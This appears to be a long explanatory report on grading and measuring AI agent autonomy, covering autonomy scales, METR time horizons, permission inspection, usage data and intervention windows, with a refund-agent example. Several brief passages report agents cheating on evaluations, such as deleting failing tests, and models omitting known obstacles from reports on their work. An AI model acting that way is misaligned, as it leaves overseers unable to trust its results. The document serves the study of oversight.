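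The extra dimensions are useful because it is hard to judge how dangerous a system is from its autonomy grade alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give A.3 both to AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and to the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it can use tools. But AlphaGo's efficacy is only E.1, because its actions affect only the game, while Claude's is E.3. A Waymo self-driving car gets A.4 and E.4.

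Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. At L1 the user is an "operator", which here means she plans and does the task while the agent helps on request. At L2 she is a collaborator who shares the work and can take over at any point. At L3 she is a consultant, and the agent plans and does the work but asks for her preferences and expertise. She can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over. At L4 she is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs her consent. At L5 she is an observer with access to the logs and an emergency off-switch.

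Antsaklis turns his definition of autonomy into a formula for its level, *L* = *M*<sub>G</sub> × *M*<sub>U</sub>, where *M*<sub>G</sub> measures the goals a system achieves (their number, importance and complexity) and *M*<sub>U</sub> measures the uncertainties it copes with. He also gives *L* = *M*<sub>G</sub> / *M*<sub>I</sub>, where *M*<sub>I</sub> measures the outside intervention the system needs. The two formulas agree if *M*<sub>I</sub> is the inverse of *M*<sub>U</sub>.

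Antsaklis illustrates both formulas with the SAE levels. He sets the goals at 10 for every level and raises the uncertainties from 0.1 at level 0 to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which gives scores of 1, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. When he instead lowers the needed intervention in even steps, from 10 to 8, 6, 4, 2 and finally 0.1, a level 4 car scores only 5 and a level 5 car still scores 100. Both formulas rank the levels in the same order, but the gaps between scores depend on the values chosen for each level, so a score of 80 doesn't mean twice as much autonomy as a score of 40.

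### Grading the refund agent

The shop's agent might receive these grades. The numbers for Antsaklis are invented, because his formula has no standard way to measure goals or uncertainties.

| Scale | What it grades | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides, and who hears about it | 7 for refunds up to $50, 5 for larger ones |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Automation of four functions | High for gathering and analysis; high for decision and action up to $50, lower above it |
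| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | A.3, E.2, GC.3, G.2 |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | L4, approver |
| Antsaklis | Goals times uncertainties | 15 out of 100, if goals score 3 and uncertainties 5 |

Some of these grades are debatable. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, an agent in a mediated environment affects the world only through people, and an agent in a physical environment handles tangible objects. The refund agent fits neither category well, because it moves money without a person in between but doesn't handle tangible objects.

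Changing one feature of the agent at a time shows why the scales disagree. If the shop raises the limit from $50 to $5,000, a $400 refund moves from level 5 to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The agent stays at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the manager still approves anything over the limit. Its Antsaklis score also stays the same, because its capabilities haven't changed. If the shop replaces the Monday report with a log that the manager can consult, small refunds move from level 7 to level 8, but her role as approver doesn't change. A better model that can resolve complaints about lost parcels raises the Antsaklis score but doesn't change her role.

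Raising the limit is probably the most dangerous of these changes, because the largest mistake the agent can make without approval becomes a hundred times bigger. Someone who knew only that the agent was "L4" would not know that the limit had changed.

Grading the four functions separately also shows that the manager decides on every large refund from a summary that the agent wrote. If the agent has misread the customer's complaint, she may approve a mistake she had no way to see. She could reduce this risk by having the original email attached to each draft.

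### The objection to a single ladder

Jeffrey Bradshaw and three co-authors reject the idea of a ladder. "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" (2013) lists among its myths the beliefs that autonomy has only one dimension and that levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning new systems. The paper distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. An agent that understands the returns policy perfectly but may refund only $50 has high self-sufficiency and low self-directedness. An agent with a $5,000 limit and a poor grasp of the policy has the reverse. Both agents could get the same grade on a single scale, although the shop could safely give the first more authority and should give the second less.

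They also argue that a machine is autonomous only for particular tasks in particular situations. The refund agent may need no help in an ordinary week but a lot during a product recall. Automating part of a job also changes a person's work rather than just reducing it. The manager who no longer answers email has to learn how the agent fails and what its reports leave out. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board had already advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy, partly because they focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with people.

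Even a carefully written scale may not give agents more power to act at each level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale developed at the oil company ExxonMobil for deciding what agents may do. At the lowest level, A1, an agent carries out small tasks when a person calls it. At A2 it only advises, and people carry out everything. At A3 it carries out whole workflows under supervision, at A4 it pursues goals within fixed limits without step-by-step supervision, and at A5 it exercises authority that the organisation has delegated to it. The scope of an agent's work grows at each level, but its power to act does not, because it can take actions at A1, only advise at A2, and take actions again at A3.

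The objection is correct about whole systems, but levels still work for a single kind of action under stated conditions. The manager has less control over $400 refunds if the agent issues them unasked than if it waits for her approval, and no other dimension reverses that order. Parasuraman and his co-authors, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, already grade several things separately instead of using a single scale. An operator can go further and grade each important action, so that the shop's records would show "refunds up to $50: acts, then reports weekly" instead of one level for the agent.

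A grade for a whole system can still serve as an upper limit. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would state the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher, and the body would run its own tests. A certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it if the agent were given access to a new database.

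### Whether capability decides the level

In "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in 2023 that connects autonomy to capability. The AI starts as a tool, then becomes a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher roles. On this view, people will hand over more to AI systems as the systems become more capable.

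Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability. They illustrate this with an imaginary agent that has the same model, tools and computer at all five levels. The levels differ only in when the agent stops for the user and what she can do about its work. In the example, she wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1 she plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and completes her code. At L3 the agent writes a plan for her to comment on and consults her about which literature to read. At L5 it delivers a finished report with its own analysis and charts.

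The two positions differ less than they seem to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that "Levels of AGI" grades autonomy separately from performance and generality. Morris and her colleagues also accept that a low level of autonomy may suit a task even when the system is capable of more. The remaining dispute is over whether a system's capability sets an upper limit on its autonomy.

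Zheng and colleagues build such a ceiling into their procedure. Reviewers first grade the system's capability from C1 to C5, and each grade allows at most the corresponding level of permission. They then choose a permitted level at which the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level, A1, is too risky, the company has to redesign the system. Reviewers grade the system as a whole because agents that can each handle only a defined task may be able to pursue a broad goal together.

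The ceiling is sensible advice, but it has exceptions. A thermostat can run unwatched because its task is so narrow, and Feng and colleagues make the same point about weak agents with simple, well-defined tasks. Nothing prevents an operator from exceeding the ceiling either, so the shop could still give a bad agent a $5,000 limit.

Capability is also hard to separate from the chosen level in testing. Feng and colleagues suggest running an agent on a set of tasks without a user, then adding more and more help until its success rate passes a threshold, and assigning its level by how much help it needed. But an agent may fail without help either because it can't do the work or because its developer made it wait for approval. Both failures produce the same grade, so the tester has to read the logs to find the cause.

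As a system becomes more capable, its operators feel pressure to give it more autonomy. Once the manager has approved two hundred drafts in a row without a correction, the approval step looks like a waste of her time. Feng's argument makes clear that even then, somebody at the shop has to decide to drop that step or raise the refund limit.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade agents by how much of a program's course the model controls, and argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the highest level should be ruled out. At the lowest level, the model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between paths, and at the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs. A multi-step agent, like the shop's, also decides whether to continue and what to do next, using functions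 that people wrote. At the top, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

They base their case on a review of product descriptions, industry surveys and research, from which they drew fourteen values that agents might serve or harm. They find that greater autonomy brings both benefits and risks for five of these, including efficiency and assistiveness, and raises the risk for four others: safety, security, privacy and flexibility. The remaining five, such as accuracy and truthfulness, suffer from faults in the underlying model that autonomy makes worse. For example, a wrong answer can do more harm early in a long task than in a chat, because it can spoil every later step.

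The security argument best explains why Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at agents that write their own code. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a way to communicate that nobody thought to block. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that partly autonomous agents offer a better balance of the two. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

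The missile case is a good reason to keep people in decisions about nuclear weapons, but it is less relevant to agents whose mistakes are small or easy to undo. The review of values shows what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does, so it can't establish that the risks outweigh the benefits for every use.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to some arguments for full autonomy. Some researchers want fully autonomous systems because building them might help explain human intelligence or counteract human irrationality. Others hope that AGI will help solve problems such as climate change and hunger, and at least one philosopher has argued that true AGI would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds AGI, people should keep some control over it. This answers those who hope for benefits, provided that a controlled system could deliver them, but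 it doesn't answer the claim that a controlled system wouldn't be AGI.

Other researchers are open to full autonomy in limited settings. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see possible exceptions in closed environments, such as simulations, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, and in work so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people intend.

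Feng's exception for complex work is the weaker of the two. A user who doesn't understand the work well enough to improve it will also struggle to notice when it has gone wrong, and at L5 all she can do about it is switch the agent off.

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy in their text as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels leaves out that condition. The payments company's overnight coding agent is therefore already fully autonomous according to the table, although Feng and colleagues place comparable coding agents at L4. A ban based on the table would forbid this common kind of product. A ban based on the text might allow the agent as long as it stays inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, so the ban's effect would depend on how well the constraints hold.

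The argument supports keeping the ability to intervene more convincingly than it supports barring agents from writing code. An operator has more control over an agent that writes code in a sealed test environment than over one with a fixed set of functions that can move money without anyone being able to stop it.

### Reversibility, stakes and speed

In practice, most operators are choosing among levels well below full autonomy. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use at ExxonMobil, each allowed one level less autonomy than it is capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work towards a broad goal by itself (C4), but the company keeps it at A3, where a person monitors it and approves important steps. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It can complete analytical tasks (C3) but may only advise (A2).

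**Reversibility** accounts for much of the difference. Engineers can check the data system's repairs against independent records and undo them. The other system's conclusions are hard to verify, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well. But reversibility also depends on how soon someone notices an error. Zheng and colleagues call the data repairs reversible but warn that an unsupervised repair could introduce errors silently. If nobody notices for a month, restoring the old data won't undo the decisions that people have already based on the bad data. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates for either system, so the two cases illustrate the company's reasoning but don't show that it chose the right levels.

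**Stakes** determine how much confidence an operator needs before letting an agent act alone. Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes work that demands expertise, and L4 for tasks with many small decisions. An agent can also work at different levels within one task, as the shop's agent does above and below $50. But judging the stakes by a single action can mislead an operator when the agent repeats that action.

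Most of the scales leave out **speed**. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say a later version of their efficacy grade could include it, along with reversibility. If an agent takes *r* actions an hour, each mistake causes a loss of *c*, and the operator needs *t* hours to notice the mistakes and stop the agent, the total loss can reach *r* × *c* × *t*.

Suppose the shop changes its returns page and the agent misreads it, so that every refund is wrong. The $50 limit makes each refund look harmless but doesn't cap the total. If the agent issues 20 refunds of $50 an hour, day and night, the manager could open Monday's report to find 3,360 bad refunds and a loss of $168,000. A daily report would reduce the loss to $24,000. A limit of $1,000 a day on total refunds would hold the week's loss to $7,000 even if she read no reports.

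Speed can also be a reason to give a system more autonomy. Some fighter aircraft have a system that takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, because there is no time to ask the pilot for approval. This is acceptable because the system has one narrow task and returns the controls to the pilot afterwards. But when an agent has a broad task and its actions are fast, damaging and irreversible, a person can't approve each one in time. The operator then has to slow the agent down or take away its power to perform those actions.

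At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the system acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. This gives the person control only if they are available during that time. With a ten-minute veto on refunds, a shop's manager could stop a bad refund at noon, but not at three in the morning when they would be asleep.

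## Measuring how much a system does alone in use

The $50 limit determines what the shop's refund agent may do alone. It doesn't show whether the agent could handle a $400 refund correctly without the manager, or how carefully she checks a draft before approving it. If she approves every draft within two seconds, the agent in practice decides the large refunds too, although its grade stays the same. An operator therefore needs to measure what a system could do alone, what it has permission to do alone, and what it does alone in practice. Researchers measure capability with timed tasks, permission by reading the program around the model, and use from records of people working with agents.

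### Time horizons

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed the most widely quoted measure of capability, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes. METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit behind the paper, has since added newer models.

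METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a time horizon is not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two hours may take an agent much less. An agent with a five-minute horizon could also sort email unsupervised for a month, because each email is a short task. METR would likewise count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

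METR tests agents on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score. To find out how long each task takes a person, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent then attempts each task six times.

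METR fits a logistic curve to these results, which gives the probability of success *P* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*b* × log₂(*h*/*t*)</sup>)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and the slope *b* determines how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* = *h*, the logarithm is zero and *P* is one half.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. The odds of success, *P*/(1 − *P*), equal *e*<sup>*b* × log₂(*h*/*t*)</sup>. At 80% the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so *b* × log₂(*h*/*t*) = ln 4, which rearranges to:

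*t*₈₀ = *h* × 2<sup>−ln 4/*b*</sup>

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.69, so its odds of success halve each time task length doubles. Since ln 4 is about 1.39, the exponent is −2, and the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, or one hour. With a slope of 0.46, the exponent is about −3, and the 80% horizon is only half an hour. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how far an operator can rely on them.

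Even 80% is a poor success rate for work that nobody checks. At a 99% success rate, the first model's horizon shrinks to about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A 50% success rate can be an average over tasks that a system always completes, tasks that it always fails, and tasks where its results vary. In METR's example, which uses tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who can find out which tasks belong to which group can delegate much more safely than the average suggests.

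### The ceiling and the problem of cheating

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May it added an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes nearly every task in the suite, it fails too few to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

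Near the ceiling, horizon estimates depend more on the statistical method. METR (2026) reported in March that it had fixed a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. Before the fix, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger one that METR (2026) introduced in January.

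The same proportional increase in horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes but rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

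Cheating causes a different kind of uncertainty, because agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, like the coding agent that deletes failing tests. METR uses language models and keywords to search its runs for this, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. In June 2026, METR had three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider them robust.

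An invented example shows how much the treatment of cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, with four honest successes, two cheats and four failures. Its success rate is 60% if the cheats count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. With a slope of 0.69, the corresponding 50% horizons are about 12 hours, 5 hours 20 minutes, and 8 hours. The lowest value best describes what the model can be trusted to finish honestly, but an operator shouldn't take it as a sign that the model needs less supervision, because a model that cheats needs more.

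### Beyond tidy tasks

METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Its two-hour tasks would take a new hire two hours, but someone who knew the project might finish sooner. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

On 20 November 2026, METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,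 its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains a widely used index of AI capabilities. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead the index. A long horizon on coding tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can take over a whole job, which includes deciding what is worth doing.

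### Reading permissions from the code

An operator can learn much about what an agent may do on its own before running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tested a method for this on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Reviewers read the program around the model and score five attributes, each at one of three levels. Two of the attributes, actions and environment, concern the agent's possible impact, and the rest concern oversight.

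| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Any code the agent writes |
| Environment | Container with limits on internet, memory or computing power | Container that protects the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds | Flexible, with no maximum |
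| Human involvement | Agent always consults a person | Agent consults a person about when to stop | Agent never consults a person |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

A container is a common kind of sandbox. Many answers about how much a system does alone can be found in a few settings. One setting, for example, controls whether an AutoGen agent seeks human input always, only at termination or never.

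Three researchers scored the autonomy of ten applications built on AutoGen. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven ran without a protective environment. Seven were at the highest autonomy level for human involvement, meaning they seldom had to ask users anything. All ten kept some kind of record. Letta was at the highest level on everything except observability, where it was at the lowest because it showed users what it was doing. GraphRag_Ollama, built to reason over a set of data, was at the lowest level for environment, orchestration and human involvement.

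Most developers left AutoGen's default oversight settings in place. Composio, an exception, consistently overrode the default that keeps code inside a container. The framework designer's choice of defaults can therefore influence how much control many operators have.

The reviewers agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For actions, kappa was only 0.30, partly because developers can add tools from outside AutoGen. This is a serious weakness because the range of possible actions largely determines how much damage an agent can do.

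The settings can also overstate how much a person is involved. An agent configured to always ask for input may carry on after a delay if its developer has set up an automatic reply. Another may ask the user for input while running a dozen sub-agents that never ask anyone. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways of finding information. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

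A reviewer could inspect the refund agent's code and find the $50 limit and the approval step in an afternoon, without risking any refunds. But if the agent's password also works on the payment provider's website, where no limit applies, the reviewer might miss it. The code also would not show how long the manager spends on each draft.

### Approvals and interruptions in use

To measure how much a system does alone in use, an operator needs records of what people and agents do. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic studied sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and measured the length of each turn, meaning how long the agent works before it stops or the user interrupts it.

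The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic inferred that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

Users can let Claude Code take every action without asking, a setting called full auto-approve. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the agent about 750 times did it in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

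These two findings are compatible. Someone who reviews each command before it runs has little reason to interrupt, because she can refuse the command instead, while someone who has switched off approvals has to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users seem to have moved from reviewing commands to watching the work, so automatic approval alone is poor evidence that nobody is supervising. Still, the average could include some who approve everything and never look. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

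On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These pauses are useful, but the operator doesn't fully control them. A new model that asks fewer questions would reduce supervision even if no one changed a setting.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People probably intervened less because the agent needed less help. The drop in interventions alone would not have been enough to rule out that they had stopped paying attention.

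### Research work inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to deploy a system. According to the news site Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed a person to intervene.

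OpenAI published newer figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learn not to delegate unsuitable tasks, the success rate rises even when the model stays the same.

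The rate also depends on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for inference, the process of running a trained model. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that work which appears complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. This is more of a concern because OpenAI found in its own tests that its newest models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they report on their work, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

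Each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day in October, eleven times as much as in May. Two-thirds ran four or more agents at once at peak times. If an agent workday is eight hours, a researcher who spent an eight-hour day only supervising would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It reported 26% in September 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

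The companies report all these figures themselves and define them differently. OpenAI's 46% is the share of tasks of a certain length that agents finished unaided. Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its research and development, including work that people supervised. A reader can't conclude from the two numbers that OpenAI's agents are more autonomous. Trends within one company are more informative, as long as its definition and mix of tasks stay the same.

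### Why the benchmark and the workplace disagree

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses company data to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is adjusted upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from benchmarks are 41 times as long as his Google figure and 33 times as long as his OpenAI figure.

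OpenAI's October figures can be checked against the logistic curve. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, success rates of 46% and 35% imply a slope of about 0.46. That puts the 50% horizon at a little over two hours and the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. The match with Naam's figure is partly luck, since he made adjustments and this calculation extrapolates from two points to much shorter tasks. Still, the calculation shows how a company can report success on nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks while its agents are reliable only on tasks that take minutes.

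Naam's comparison also has weaknesses on the benchmark side. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, which would explain much of the gap but not all of it. His benchmark figures are also estimates from general capability scores. They put the 80% horizon at nearly nine hours, which implies a 50% horizon far above the 16 hours at which METR considers its own measurements unreliable. The comparison can't establish the size of the gap, but the company data is a better guide to how often an agent will need help at work.

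Measures of speed, such as two from METR, don't show how much an AI did without people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up, but a person was working throughout. METR also investigated Anthropic from the inside. As Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that this was probably mostly because of AI. Some key findings were redacted, so outsiders can't check all of the reasoning.

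### What the readings say about control

An agent with a long time horizon could get far with a project nobody wanted before it failed on its own. Its operators may still have control of it, for example if it runs in a sealed container with a working stop command. An agent with a short horizon often fails at long tasks, but it can still do harm through short ones, such as deleting a customer database. The refund agent that misread the returns page did its damage through thousands of easy actions.

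If code inspection finds broad permissions and no approval step, the operator can't review actions to prevent a mistake and relies on noticing it afterwards. Narrow permissions limit the damage only if the code enforces them and the agent has no other way to take the same action. An approval step lets a person refuse an action, but it doesn't show that she understands what she is approving.

Usage data is the hardest to interpret. Long turns and few interruptions could mean that the agent works well or that nobody is watching, and frequent interruptions could mean that the agent is unreliable or that its supervisor is alert. Success rates help distinguish these cases, as they did for Anthropic's staff, but only if someone checks the finished work independently of the agent's report. Even then, the fact that people didn't need to intervene doesn't prove that they could have done so in time.

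## Checking whether a person can notice and step in in time

An agent may do harm within seconds, while the person supervising it has to see the problem, work out what is happening and find a way to intervene. An operator can estimate in advance how long the harm and the intervention would each take, and compare the two.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people may lose control of a machine simply because they are slower than it is. Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but argued that they may not do so until long after it has finished its task, when criticism can no longer prevent anything. He compared this to a driver who hits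 a wall before he can react to seeing it.

His main example was an IBM checkers program. It learned by reviewing past games and changing how much weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the features but could not foresee the weights or the tactics that came from them.

Wiener also argued that the power to stop a machine is not enough. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles but no sense of where his limbs are, so he falls over. Similarly, an operator with a working off-switch may not know when to use it. For example, if the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

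Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. He insisted that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He held to this view, and in later comments on another of Wiener's papers he called Wiener's concern with the dangers of automation an "obsession".

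Samuel was right that we can explain what a machine does without supposing it has a will. When the payments company's agent replaces a library, the sub-goal comes from the engineer's request. His view also keeps responsibility with the people who build and run the machine. But a programmer can write a learning method without knowing what the machine will learn. Creative Computing (1977) printed this objection, rejecting the idea that a programmer can accurately predict what a program will do if it diagnoses its own failures and changes itself. The objection applies even more strongly to language models, because engineers write the training procedure but nobody specifies the billions of weights it produces.

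Even if Samuel were right about every machine, he would not have answered the argument about speed, because the bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked. Wiener showed that people can be too slow to control a machine, but not that they always are. Whether they are too slow depends on how fast the machine does harm, how early the signs appear and how long people take to respond.

### The intervention window

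The intervention window is the time between the first sign that something is wrong and the point after which stopping no longer prevents the harm. To use it, a person has to notice the sign, understand what is happening, decide what to do and act. If *W* is the length of the window, she is in time only if

*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>understand</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> < *W*

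Suppose a warning appears ten minutes before the coding agent deletes the payments company's customer database. The on-call engineer sees the warning after one minute, takes six to work out what the agent is doing, two to decide what to do and two to withdraw its credentials. She needs eleven minutes, so she is too late although she wastes no time. An instant stop button would leave her a minute to spare. A warning that showed which database the agent was about to delete would do the same if it cut two minutes from her investigation.

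Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators as one way a control loop can fail. A late indicator leaves the engineer less time to step in, and it may come too late to use even an excellent stop button.

She can sometimes shorten the four steps. If stopping the agent would do little harm, she can stop it as soon as she sees the warning and investigate afterwards. This saves most of the eleven minutes, but she needs permission to stop an agent that may be doing nothing wrong.

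### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a program that chose no goals of its own. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the findings of the investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. A program called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code for SMARS, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The signal that switched on the new code also switched on Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and it had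 not retested the function since. So on 1 August the eighth server kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customer's order.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. That is around 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 trades a second. The loss averaged just over $10 million a minute.

If Knight had stopped the program after one minute at this average pace, it would have made about 90,000 unwanted trades and lost about $10 million, saving $450 million. These dollar figures are rough because Knight did not lose money at a steady rate. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, and its loss depended on the prices at which it could close these positions. Smaller positions are usually easier to close, so stopping early might have saved more.

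The first sign came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system at Knight began sending emails that named SMARS and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, its staff didn't generally read them, and nobody acted on them. Someone who had read the first one when it arrived would have had 89 minutes to find the faulty server before the market opened and the losses began.
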